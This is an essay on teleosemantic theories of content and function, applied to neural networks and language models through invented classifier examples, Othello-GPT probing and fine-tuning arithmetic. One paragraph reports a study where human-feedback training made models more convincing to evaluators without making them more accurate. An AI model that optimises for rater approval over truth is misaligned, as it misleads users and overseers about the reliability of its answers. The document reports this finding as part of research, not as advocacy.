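**Random weights.** The unit that computes "and" by luck has no function on Millikan's theory or Garson's. If a program instead draws hundreds of units and keeps the ones that work, those units are there because of what they do, though Garson would also require them to compete, perhaps for a single place in a circuit. Ramanujan and colleagues' networks of untrained weights are like the units the program keeps, because a search chose their connections for performing well. So two units with the same three numbers can differ in function because only one of them was tested before it was kept.

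### Does history explain anything that the weights don't?

Two networks with the same weights produce the same outputs when given the same inputs, software and random choices. Every ablation also has the same effect on both. An event during training can affect what a network does now only through something the network still contains. Someone who could work out all the consequences of the weights would therefore learn nothing more about the outputs from the training history. On this objection, functions that depend on history add nothing to explanations of behaviour.

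Some philosophers conclude that science should classify things by their causal powers alone. Swampman's kidneys would then be the same kind of thing as Davidson's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues in reply that, on this view, the kidneys of people on dialysis would not count as kidneys, because they lack the powers of healthy ones. Classifying this way would also be a radical change for biology, which already groups species and offspring by descent.

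Papineau concedes that a history of selection does not itself cause anything now, and that we would not need it for prediction if we fully understood present causal powers. He thinks it helps because our understanding is incomplete. If people use an old bicycle as a spinning wheel, knowing that it was built as a bicycle helps explain why it spins cotton awkwardly. This defence is weaker for networks than for brains, because developers can read every weight and rerun the network as often as they like. Gao and colleagues, for example, predicted their bracket circuit's errors from the wiring alone. But developers who can read a large model's weights are still far from understanding them, so the model's history remains a useful source of hypotheses.

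A better reply is that we have to explain why a network contains a particular head, as well as how the network behaves. A head that continues repeated phrases is present in a trained model because continuing them lowered the loss, but in a compiled model with identical weights it is there because a programmer wanted it. We can't tell from the weights alone which explanation is true.

Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that this is the wrong kind of explanation for a theory of what representation is. The structure of H2O explains how water behaves, but Swampman shows that a history of selection does not explain how a creature behaves now. Papineau replies in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (2022) that the nature of a kind explains why its members share their features, not how each member works. For example, all copies of *Moby Dick* have the same words because they descend from one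 original, although the ink on a page is enough to explain what a reader sees there.

A network's history supports predictions about other networks that its weights alone can't support. Suppose two models with identical weights both place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, one because its training texts did and the other because somebody edited its weights. The same repair would work on both. But other models trained on those texts probably make the same mistake, whereas the edit affects only copies of the edited model and models derived from it.

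History can also set a standard for error. Two networks might each multiply their input by 1.6. Developers trained one to convert miles into kilometres, and trained the other to add a 50% markup to prices but stopped training too early. Given 10, both output 16. The distance network is right to the nearest kilometre, but the price network is wrong because it should output 15, and inspecting the weights would not reveal this difference.

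This part of the reply succeeds only partly, because there are other ways to set a standard. Papineau himself points out that theories based on present success rather than history can also separate correct representations from incorrect ones. If a shop is using the price network, its losses or complaints are enough to show that 16 is too high. History matters more for a file that nobody is using, because it has no present successes or failures to judge it by. A researcher who only wants to know how the network gets from 10 to 16 needs no standard of error.

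## How teleosemantics derives meaning from function

A theory of what an inner state means needs a standard of error, because a state that can mean something can also be wrong. The simplest theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, doesn't provide one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down a street and take it for a cat. The paper has put your brain into the state that cats usually cause. On the simple theory, that state represents cats or crumpled paper, so you have made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because every apparent error adds another item to the list of things the state represents. Jerry Fodor pointed it out in 1987.

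Replacing causes with correlations doesn't explain error either. Suppose a brain area that responds to faces responds the same way to some electrical outlets. Baker and colleagues point out that if the response represents whatever it carries information about, it represents "a face or something that looks like one" and is correct in both cases. It is wrong about the outlet only if the area has some task, such as recognising people. But researchers can describe a creature's tasks in many ways, and which responses count as errors depends on the description they choose.

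Teleosemantics uses a state's function to determine what it represents. This makes error possible. Just as a heart can fail to pump, a state whose function is to occur when a cat is present can occur when there is only paper. Fred Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but he saw that one must still say which function that is. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which for them is downwards, into mud that contains little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. The magnets have then failed if their function is to indicate where oxygen is scarce, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

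The theory also has supporters among researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to do what people want. One of them, Abram Demski, wrote in 2023 that he had converted to it. In his version, a symbol means whatever something has optimised it to reflect accurately. On this view, a map is about a city because the mapmaker changed the map to fit the city. The city isn't about the map, even though each carries information about the other. Demski counts a speaker's deliberate choice of words as optimisation, as well as blind selection, so his version doesn't by itself explain meaning without relying on minds.

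### What the frog's signal means

When something small and dark moves past a frog's eyes, the frog's visual system produces a signal, and its motor system responds by flicking out the tongue. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether the signal means that there is a fly, that there is food, or that there is something small, dark and moving.

Millikan treats every representation as a message between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, it is the producer, and the nearby beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. Millikan finds the content by looking at past occasions when consumers did what selection favoured them for, and identifying what the message had to correspond to for them to succeed in the usual way. Diving saved beavers when there was danger, so the splash means danger. It can mean this despite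 many false alarms, provided it was right often enough for selection to favour diving.

In the frog, the consumer is the prey-catching mechanism, whose function is to supply food. Snapping fed earlier frogs only when there was food in front of them, so the signal means "frog food here, now". A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made an error. Frogs also needed oxygen to benefit from snapping, but the signal doesn't mean that there is oxygen, because oxygen is present whether or not the signal occurs.

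Neander begins with the producer instead. A system responds to something, in her sense, if that thing causes the system to change, and a signal represents what the system has the function of responding to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her argument, the crucial step is that selection can't favour a system for a sensitivity it never had. A frog's eyes and brain are sensitive to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so the signal means "something small, dark and moving". Light also causes the signal, but the signal doesn't mean "a certain pattern of light", because the frog responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

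For Neander, then, the frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly but been unlucky. Frogs can still misperceive. Those with damage to the thalamus, a brain region, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs, which are neither small nor dark.

Papineau derives content from successful action. For people, he starts with desires, each of which is for the effect that past selection or learning favoured it for producing. A belief is then true under the conditions that guarantee acting on it will satisfy the desire. If you go to the fridge because you are hungry and hold a certain belief, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. Frogs may have no separate beliefs and desires, and in 1998 Papineau doubted that their signals had any definite content. In 2016 he extended the theory to them by taking a signal's content to be the condition that ensures the resulting behaviour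 fulfils the mechanism's specific function. If that function is to get food, the frog's signal means food.

Shea's theory also derives meaning from success. An inner state represents the feature of the world whose relation to that state explains how the system achieves its task. If the frog's task is to catch food, the signal's correlation with food explains the frog's success directly. Its correlation with small, dark things explains that success only because such things are usually food. Unlike Millikan, Shea doesn't need to divide a system into producers and consumers, which makes his theory easier to apply to brains and networks whose parts are densely connected. Shea (2019) replies to reviewers of his book *Representation in Cognitive Science* in a paper of the same name. He addresses Frances Egan's objection that the theory depends on the interests of whoever is giving the explanation.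 If she is right, the theory has the same weakness as choosing a description of the task.

### Fodor's argument

PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, a guide to the literature, describes indeterminacy as the main objection to theories of this kind. Fodor gave the best-known version in 1990:

1. According to teleosemantics, the content of the frog's signal depends on what selection favoured the frog's detector for detecting.
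2. In the surroundings where frogs evolved, all flies were small, dark, moving things, and all small, dark, moving things were flies.
3. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things therefore led to exactly the same meals.
4. So selection cannot have favoured detecting one rather than the other.
5. But the two contents disagree about errors. A pellet makes "fly" false and "small, dark, moving thing" true.

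Selection therefore doesn't determine the detector's content. We can describe the detector's function either way, but if its content depends on which description we choose, then the content depends on people's thoughts, which teleosemantics can't take for granted. Premise 2 is false of real frogs, and Fodor assumed it only for the sake of argument.

The usual reply rejects step 4, because selection *for* a property depends on what that property causes, not on what accompanies it. Most philosophers accept this, but it doesn't settle what the frog's signal means. Flies' nutritional value kept frogs alive, and their size, colour and movement let frogs find them, so both kinds of property made a difference.

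Neander uses an example about antelopes to show how general the difficulty is. A change in their haemoglobin lets them take up more oxygen. They can then graze on higher ground, where the pasture is richer, which makes them healthier and lets them have more young. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects. The theories of content avoid the indeterminacy by picking one link in such a chain, and each choice has a drawback.

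If the consumer's needs determine a signal's content, that content may be far too specific. An infected fly does a frog no good, and neither does a healthy one if a crow is standing nearby, so the frog's signal would seem to mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan answers that it could mean this only if the frog's visual system were sensitive to signs of infection and crows, which it isn't. This is plausible, but it makes content depend partly on the producer, and it's unclear how well that fits her original theory.

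Choosing what the producer responds to creates the opposite problem. Responding to the pellet no longer counts as a mistake, and the theory can't easily explain how animals represent what they can't directly detect. Millikan asks how a tortoise could think "food this way" when nutritional value is invisible. Neander limits her theory to perception, so she needs another account of concepts such as *tomorrow*, since future days don't cause thoughts.

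Some philosophers don't choose a single link. Nicholas Agar proposed that the signal means "small, dark, moving food", to include every property that mattered. On this view, though, the signal is false whenever one of those properties is missing, even if the frog gets a good meal. Manolo Martínez proposed that the signal refers to the natural kind that explains why the properties occur together, and so means something like "fly". This works best where there is such a kind, and Artiga has tried to extend it to cases where there isn't.

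Others accept the indeterminacy. Bergman argued in 2021 that it resembles ordinary vagueness and is harmless in frogs. This is the simplest response, and perhaps the right one for frogs. But a person can wonder whether something small and dark is a fly, so defenders of this response must explain why human thoughts don't have the same indeterminacy.

### Wolves on snow

An invented example shows how the dispute applies to networks. Developers train a classifier on 1,000 photographs, 500 of wolves and 500 of dogs. Every wolf stands on snow and every dog on grass. During training, the network forms a unit whose activation a is 1 if the picture contains snow and 0 if it doesn't. The last layer uses it to calculate a score,

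score = 6a − 3

and gives "wolf" a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−score)). For snow, the score is 3 and the probability is about 0.953. For grass, the score is −3 and the probability is about 0.047. The network therefore gives the right answer a probability of 0.953 on every training picture, and the loss is about 0.05. If the unit's activation stayed at its average of 0.5, the network would give every picture a probability of 0.5, and the loss would be 0.69.

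Now somebody shows the network an image of a dog on snow. The unit fires, and the network gives "wolf" a probability of 95%. The answer is wrong, but whether the unit's signal is also wrong depends on the signal's content.

On Millikan's theory, the consumer is the last layer. Its function, which it derives from the training program, is to give "wolf" a high probability when there is a wolf. The unit's firing helped the last layer do this when there was a wolf, so the firing means "wolf" and is an error when the unit fires for the snowy dog. Papineau's 2016 theory gives the same result, because the presence of a wolf makes the answer "wolf" succeed.

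If one extends Neander's theory from animal perception to networks, the firing means "snow", because the earlier layers, which produce the signal, respond to snow and would respond the same way without the wolf. The signal is then correct when the image shows a dog in snow, and the network goes wrong only in the last step, from snow to "wolf".

Shea's theory assigns this unit the content "wolf" if the task is to name the animal and the network relies on this unit alone, because the unit's correlation with wolves then explains the network's success most directly. If the last layer instead combined the unit's signal with others for pointed ears and long muzzles, an explanation of the network's success would probably mention snow, ears and muzzles as separate pieces of evidence, and "snow" would be the better content.

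A second test picture separates the theories further. Suppose the unit also fires on a wolf standing on white sand.

| Theory | What the firing means | Dog on snow | Wolf on white sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Wolf | Error | Correct |
| Neander, extended to networks | Snow | Correct | Error |
| Papineau in 2016 | Wolf | Error | Correct |
| Shea, if the unit works alone | Wolf | Error | Correct |
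| Agar's combination | Wolf on snow | Error | Error |
| Accepting indeterminacy | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

The small, dark thing that the frog detects is its food, whereas the snow that the unit detects is not the wolf. The unit is more like the kimu, imaginary creatures that Paul Pietroski described in 1992. The kimu enjoy seeing red, so each morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours their response to red for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the kimu's inner state means "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski finds this incredible, because the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

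"Wolf" is a similarly strange label for a unit that doesn't respond to wolves. Neander and Schulte object that consumer-based contents don't suit the science of vision, which explains how a brain first represents visible surfaces and only later works out what they belong to. This objection is persuasive for networks too, because a researcher who labels the unit "snow" can predict the mistake about the dog, which the label "wolf" would not lead them to expect. The consumer-based content is useful instead for explaining why training connected the unit to the answer "wolf" rather than to "dog".

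### Rerunning the history

Baker and colleagues describe experiments in which frogs reportedly hunted cardboard cutouts that were shaped and moved roughly like worms, just as they hunted real worms. Such experiments help to show what today's frogs respond to, but they don't show what benefited the frogs' ancestors, and nobody can repeat the evolution of frogs to find out.

Fodor's second premise is an unrealistic assumption about frogs, but developers can check all 1,000 of the classifier's training pictures and confirm that it is exactly true of wolves and snow. They can then change the pictures and retrain the network to test which properties made a difference, which makes the causal reply to Fodor much more useful.

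For example, they could add some dogs on snow. Each snowy wolf pushes up the weight connecting the unit to the score in proportion to 1 − 0.953 = 0.047, while each snowy dog pushes it down in proportion to 0.953, so one snowy dog cancels out about 20 snowy wolves. If half the wolves and half the dogs stood on snow, snow would not help tell them apart, and training would not favor connecting the unit to the answer.

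They could also paint over the wolves in the original pictures, leaving empty snow with the label "wolf". The unit would lower the loss exactly as before. This result would support Neander's claim that the producer responds only to snow, but it would also raise a new difficulty for consumer-based theories. During training, the last layer needed a match with the label. If someone had mislabelled ten snowy dogs as wolves, firing on those dogs would have lowered the loss too. The candidates therefore include "a picture that people label 'wolf'", and excluding it requires an explanation of what makes the labels themselves about wolves.

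However, rerunning the training cannot settle whether the content is "snow" or "wolf", because proponents of different theories can agree about everything that happened in training, and about what would have happened with other pictures, and still disagree about which of these facts determines content. In a larger network, the wiring is also not enough to identify the consumer, because one unit may send its signal to thousands of others that use it in different ways.

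The loss can be computed even for pictures outside the training set, but it doesn't settle what the unit's signal means. If the snowy dog is labelled "dog", the loss on it is about 3.05, sixty times the loss on a training picture. There is no comparable measure for a pellet that no ancestral frog met. The loss measures only the error in the network's answer, so the unit's signal could still be a correct report of snow. The snowy dog also played no part in training, so a selected-effect theory can't use its loss to explain why the unit is there.

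Neander's and Millikan's theories sometimes agree, as they do about the circuit for modular addition. Its function might be to add any two numbers, or only the pairs in its training set. The circuit's inner states vary with the sum, and the circuit isn't sensitive to whether a pair was in the training set, so on Neander's approach training can't have selected it for responding to that difference. On Millikan's approach, the later layers succeeded because the inner states corresponded to the sum. Both theories make the sum the content, so a wrong signal for a pair outside the training set would be an error.

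## Whether language models represent the world

The wolf classifier received pictures of wolves, but a text-only language model takes in and puts out only tokens, so it is harder to see how any of its components could be about anything except text. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar problem, which he called the symbol grounding problem, for older AI programs that manipulated symbols according to rules. He compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where looking up an unknown word leads only to other unknown words and never to the things they stand for.

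In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about networks, which calculate with vectors, or lists of numbers. They argue that language models can have inner states that are about the world, regardless of how anyone interprets them. They don't claim that language models understand anything or have minds.

### Uranium at second hand

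Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions from teleosemantics:

- The state carries information about something in the world because of a causal connection between them, as smoke carries information about fire.
- A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying this information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the first condition the easier one to meet. The people who wrote the training text had seen, measured or heard about the things they described, so their text carries information about those things, and a model's activations can carry it too. The causal chain from the things to the model is long, but people's thoughts also often depend on long causal chains. Most people have never handled enriched uranium, for example, but can think about it because they learned of it from others.

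Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that words often occur far from the things they refer to. People write about coconuts that are absent, past or imaginary. This would be a serious problem if a model's internal state had to indicate a nearby coconut, but it matters less for general facts. A text that mentions Paris is poor evidence that the writer was in Paris, but it may be good evidence about which country Paris is in.

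*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that models learn patterns in how people describe the world, not patterns in the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can freely alter the texts and ratings used in training, so nothing guarantees that a model will continue to track the facts. Both descriptions are accurate, but a state can carry information even if nothing guarantees that it will. A child with a bad textbook is in a similar position, though the child can sometimes check the world directly. The second condition is harder to meet.

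### What fine-tuning rewards

A language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and its success depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can also select components for something the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world correctly.

Their main argument relies on fine-tuning. In their simplest example, human judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with more true statements and fewer false ones. Training then makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. A component that carries information about the relevant facts helps to produce such answers, so training keeps or strengthens it because it carries that information. Its function is then to track those facts, and it misrepresents them when it fails. It can have this function even if the model makes many mistakes, just as a beaver's splash means danger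 even though some splashes are false alarms.

Goldstein and Levinstein treat training as artificial selection and hold that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. That role alone doesn't identify what each component tracks. They also acknowledge that training directly pressures a model to produce plausible or pleasing text, not to represent the truth.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that fine-tuning adds little to an already impressive model, so it would be odd if it determined whether the model means anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive behaviour and meaning are separate matters, since some very simple animals have meaningful inner states. The reply is fair, but they accept a strange consequence, much like the Swampman case. If a model that had only been pre-trained happened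 to have the same weights as a fine-tuned one, its states would lack whatever meaning the fine-tuned model's states owe to fine-tuning.

### A board the network never saw

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone may sometimes be enough for a language model to represent the world. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions of it.

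Their main evidence comes from Othello, a two-player game on a 64-square board. A player places a disc to trap lines of the opponent's discs and then flips them, so one move can change many squares. There are more than 24 million legal sequences of ten moves.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on about 20 million Othello games, each written as a list of moves such as F5 D6 C3. A program generated the games by choosing legal moves at random. The researchers gave the network no rules and no picture of a board, but its top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. They also trained a version on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. It made illegal moves only about 0.02% of the time, so memorising games can't explain its success.

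The researchers then trained probes, small separate networks that classify each square as black, white or empty from Othello-GPT's activations. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, or roughly one per board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from it. To test whether Othello-GPT used the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations so that the probe classified one square differently, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 without the change. For boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

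These probes were slightly complex. The simplest kind, which can only add up weighted activations, was wrong about more than 20% of squares. In 2023 Neel Nanda and two colleagues found that simple probes work well if they classify discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging either to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and changing its activations along one direction is enough to flip a disc in that representation.

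Researchers have found similar results in other networks. The Decoder's *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models* reports that researchers in Copenhagen trained seven language models on Othello moves, and all of them developed representations of the board. Chen, Yuan and colleagues found in *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?* that adding pictures of the board to the training improves performance and robustness.

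But a network can make legal moves without tracking the board consistently. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks treat two sequences of moves alike when both lead to the same position and so allow the same legal continuations. A network trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games did badly, although most of its moves were legal. The researchers also trained networks on routes through Manhattan. These networks gave almost perfect directions, but the street maps implicit in their answers contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, forcing detours, one network's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

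For networks trained on random games, this is good evidence that training selected inner states for tracking the position. It is less clear whether the position is part of the world outside the text. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the rules of Othello to a grammar, which allows some sequences and forbids others. Nobody played the random games on a physical board, and a list of moves completely determines the position, so a network that tracked the text perfectly couldn't be wrong about the board. Most text isn't like this, because facts can change while the sentences about them stay the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect pre-training to produce representations of the world only in limited domains.

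### Resemblances that explain success

Researchers who probe ordinary language models also find structures that resemble the world, such as a tendency to put words for similar colours close together in activation space. Williams calls this a structural correspondence, meaning that one can match the inner states to outside things so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things, as on a map. But such correspondences are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and this would not mean that the frog represents asteroids.

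Williams therefore adds two requirements. The network's processing must be sensitive to the relations between its inner states, and the correspondence between those relations and the outside structure must help explain the network's success. There is some evidence that models meet the first. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that some models get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector in certain layers. Adding the same vector when the model would otherwise answer "China" can produce "Beijing". However, the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

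The second requirement is harder to test, because the way people use colour words is structured much like the colours themselves. A model might succeed because its activations match patterns of word use, and match the colours only as a side effect.

Williams uses an imaginary case to distinguish the task of stating facts from the task of predicting text. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people still write "Warsaw". A model that hasn't been retrained also answers "Warsaw", which fails as a statement of the capital but succeeds as a prediction of likely text. Following Shea, Williams uses the model's training history to decide which task it has. Pre-training stabilised likely continuations, whether or not they were true, since a false continuation isn't an error when the training text contains it. Fine-tuning on human ratings can reward answers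 for being true, so Williams considers it a serious possibility that text-only models represent the world.

### Beliefs in between

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to reach a more sceptical conclusion. It argues that a pre-trained model's activations represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words tend to appear together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs expressed in texts and in ratings of the model's outputs. According to the paper, a model can still be competent about the world, and can even understand, without having states directed at it. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that a model as a whole represents a class of appropriate text, which its makers determine.

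One might understandably say "beliefs" here, because different beliefs among the raters would have changed training even if the facts had stayed the same. A change in the facts would have made no difference to training if the raters had still believed and preferred the same things.

But evolution also works through intermediate causes. Food influenced the evolution of frogs only because it affected their survival and reproduction. If some frogs had left just as many young without eating, selection would have favoured them equally. Selection still favoured frogs for catching food. Similarly, training can select a component for tracking a fact if the raters' beliefs depended on that fact, as they do when raters look up the answer but not when they share a myth. The same model may therefore represent the world on one subject and only people's beliefs on another.

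Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, thinks a language model has the wrong kind of link to the world even when its human raters are right. A frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry, whereas training selects a language model for producing adequate language, so its selection history is connected to the world through the raters. For Cojocariu, grounding starts with an organism's own encounters with things. A child deals with cats before she learns the word "cat", so the word attaches to a connection she already has.

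Sniffer dogs show that human judgement in training doesn't by itself rule out meaning. A handler rewards the dog for sitting when the handler believes it is beside explosives, yet it still seems natural to take the dog's signal to mean "explosives", or at least their smell. But the dog can smell the explosives itself, whereas a text-only model trained with human feedback depends on people for both its information and its rewards. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this complete dependence is a substantial difference from animals, but argue that it concerns how a state gets its meaning, not whether the state has any.

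The training of some systems depends less on what people believe. In programming, the reward can come from running the model's code against tests, so nobody has to judge the answer, although people usually write the tests. In a post published after their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, and argue that training keeps some of these models' inner states because they help the robot's actions succeed. For example, a robot that misjudges where a cup is can knock it over, regardless of what its trainers believe.

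### Meaning from public language

Grindrod thinks the debate has focused too much on models' inner states. He asks instead whether their words mean anything, and answers with theories of language rather than theories of mind. On Millikan's theory, words form families through copying, and speakers kept using "Paris" because it helped them communicate about the city. A model's "Paris" is also a copy, because different usage in the training text would have led to different words in the output. It therefore has the same function as the other copies, even if no inner state of the model is about Paris.

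Grindrod also applies Gareth Evans's account of names, on which a name refers to something through a shared practice. People who know the thing keep the practice going, and others can take part without having met the thing. On both theories, a model's words have meaning because the model depends on human text, a dependence that critics usually count against it.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) disagrees, arguing that models lack the intentions that meaning requires. They are trained throughout to predict tokens, the paper argues, so if they intend anything, it is to predict tokens. This doesn't describe reinforcement learning well, since the reward depends on the answer the model produced, not on whether each token matches a text. A more basic disagreement is over whether meaning requires intentions. A person who reads aloud a sentence in a language they don't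 know may mean nothing by it, but the sentence still has a meaning. Grindrod's view requires only that a model's outputs have this kind of meaning. This meaning also makes an output true or false, regardless of what the components that produced it represent.

### The Great Wall from the Moon

Someone might ask a language model whether the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. It isn't, though many people believe it is. Many texts mention the myth only to correct it.

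Suppose 80% of the pre-training texts that answer this question say "yes". The model's average loss on these texts is lowest, at about 0.50, when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. If it gave the true answer, "no", a probability of 0.99, its average loss would be about 3.69. Training therefore selects for likely text here. It moves the model towards 0.8, and would do the same if the wall were visible and 80% of the texts still said "yes".

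Tracking the truth might still help at this stage. If the myth appears mostly in casual conversation and the correction mostly in reference works, a model can predict both better by distinguishing the two kinds of text. It then needs information about the claims in reference works, which are usually true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) takes seriously the hypothesis that models represent whether some sentences are true, because this is useful in many contexts.

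In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from answers that people write. If the person answering this question believes the myth, saying "yes" lowers the loss. Training selects for agreeing with the writer. For simplicity, suppose this stage leaves the odds of "yes" at 4 to 1.

**Human ratings.** Raters compare the two answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. It gives the answers rewards r_yes and r_no such that

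probability that a rater prefers "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(r_no − r_yes))

If 70 of 100 raters prefer "yes", the reward difference r_yes − r_no is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Reinforcement learning then raises the reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. This selects for the raters' approval, whether or not "yes" is true. If the penalty has a strength of 1, the best balance between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of "yes" by exp(0.85), or about 2.33. The odds rise to about 9.3 to 1, and the probability of "yes" rises from 0.8 to 0.90.

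Now suppose the developers pay raters to check the answer, and 90 of 100 prefer "no". The odds of "yes" fall from 4:1 to 4:9, so the model gives "no" a probability of about 0.69. This time the truth made a difference, because astronauts couldn't see the wall, reference works reported this, and the raters read them. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a component that training strengthened because it carried this fact can represent the fact. According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, the component represents what the raters believed.

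### Telling truth, approval and likely text apart

When careful raters judge answers about well-known facts, the true answers are usually also the ones the raters approve and the ones likely to appear in text. To separate these three properties, researchers need answers that have some of them but not others. Suppose a component is active when the model treats an answer as right. The table shows when the component should be active if it tracks only truth, only approval or only likely text.

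| Test answer | Truth | Rater approval | Likely text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surprising true result that raters reject and texts usually deny | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| A convincing false answer that raters accept but texts rarely give | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| A popular myth that raters recognise as false | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

Existing experiments cover parts of this table. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, as one would expect if pre-training selects for likely text, since larger models imitate such text better.

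Approval can also diverge from truth. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge each answer from models fine-tuned with human feedback. Fine-tuning made the models better at convincing these evaluators but did not make their answers more accurate. On questions about long passages, the evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24%.

There is also evidence that language models represent truth. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in the activation space of Llama models that separated true statements from false ones, even in sets where the false statements tended to be more probable. Changing activations along such a direction could make a model treat a false statement as true. This is hard to explain if the direction tracks only how likely text is. But the statements were simple and uncontroversial, such as which country a city is in, so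 the direction might instead track what careful writers say.

Even if a component passed every test for truth in the table, training might not have selected it for tracking the truth. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to repeat the fine-tuning from one checkpoint with the same questions, once with raters who check the answers and once with raters who rely on memory. If a component grows stronger only in the first run, checking made the difference. A third run could use careful raters whose reference works contain deliberate errors. If the same component grew stronger for agreeing with these misled raters, their beliefs would be enough to explain its growth in that run. Supporters of Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this result and still say that, in the ordinary run, the raters' beliefs depended on the facts. The two sides would then disagree about which link in the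 chain from fact to belief to reward the component represents, much as philosophers disagree about whether the frog's signal means food or something small and dark.

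## Functions from training and functions from human intentions

People may build or use a network for purposes that differ from what training favoured. For example, most of a model's components may exist because they helped it predict text, while its users want true answers. Perhaps a component's function depends on what people want from the network and not on its training history. Philosophers of technology have developed several theories of how tools and machines get their functions, some of which can be extended to networks.

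### A zipper that doesn't work yet

On the simplest theory, intentionalism, an object's function is whatever its designer, maker or user intends it to do. This theory suits inventions well. If Gideon Sundback, who invented the zipper, had built an early version that didn't work, he could still have said that its function was to bind two edges of cloth. Artiga thinks a theory should allow for such cases and for "phantom" functions, which no object of the relevant kind has ever performed. For example, the function of the nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, is to protect people from the evil eye, which doesn't exist.

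However, some artifacts seem to have functions that nobody intends, which the sociologist Robert Merton called latent functions. A totem pole can strengthen a group's identity even if no one in the group means it to. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, adds that many designs begin as accidents. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant, and Frank Epperson discovered the popsicle by leaving a fruit drink with a stick in it outside on a freezing night. So intentions don't always explain where a design came from. These accidents are weaker evidence against intentionalism about functions, because somebody noticed each one and then made more of the product on purpose.

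Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas proposed a more demanding theory in *Technical Functions* (2010). They start from use plans, which are series of actions with an object that are meant to achieve a goal, such as pulling up a slider to close a jacket. Designers work out these plans and communicate them to users. Roughly, people can ascribe the function F to an object, relative to a plan, if

- they believe that the object can do F and that the plan works partly for this reason,
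- they can justify these beliefs, for example from tests or an instruction manual, and
- the designers selected the object for this capacity and passed the plan on.

On the use-plan theory, a carefully designed prototype can have a function that it turns out to be unable to perform, because a justified belief that it will work can be false. In 2013 Ali Razeghi claimed to have invented a time machine. Artiga counts bringing the future to the present as its function, but on the use-plan theory it probably doesn't have that function, because nobody has good reason to believe that it works.

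Other philosophers extend the selected-effect theory to artifacts. Beth Preston holds that an artifact has a proper function if people have gone on reproducing things of its kind because of what earlier ones did. Prehistoric projectile points, for example, were probably for killing animals, and people seem to have kept making them because they killed animals. On Eaton's similar account, someone notices that a trait performs well and selects it for reproduction in later artifacts.

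The first zipper has no such history, so it has no function of this kind on these theories. Preston also recognises causal-role functions, which cover a new zipper that works but not one that doesn't. Millikan can say that the one that doesn't work has a derived proper function, which comes from the inventor's intention. Artiga combines intention with reproduction. In his theory, F is a paradigm case of an artifact's function if people have reproduced things of the artifact's type partly because they did F, and if an agent with control over the artifact designs it, makes it or intends to use it for F. An effect that meets only one of these conditions can still be a marginal case. The first zipper meets the second condition, and the totem pole may meet the first.

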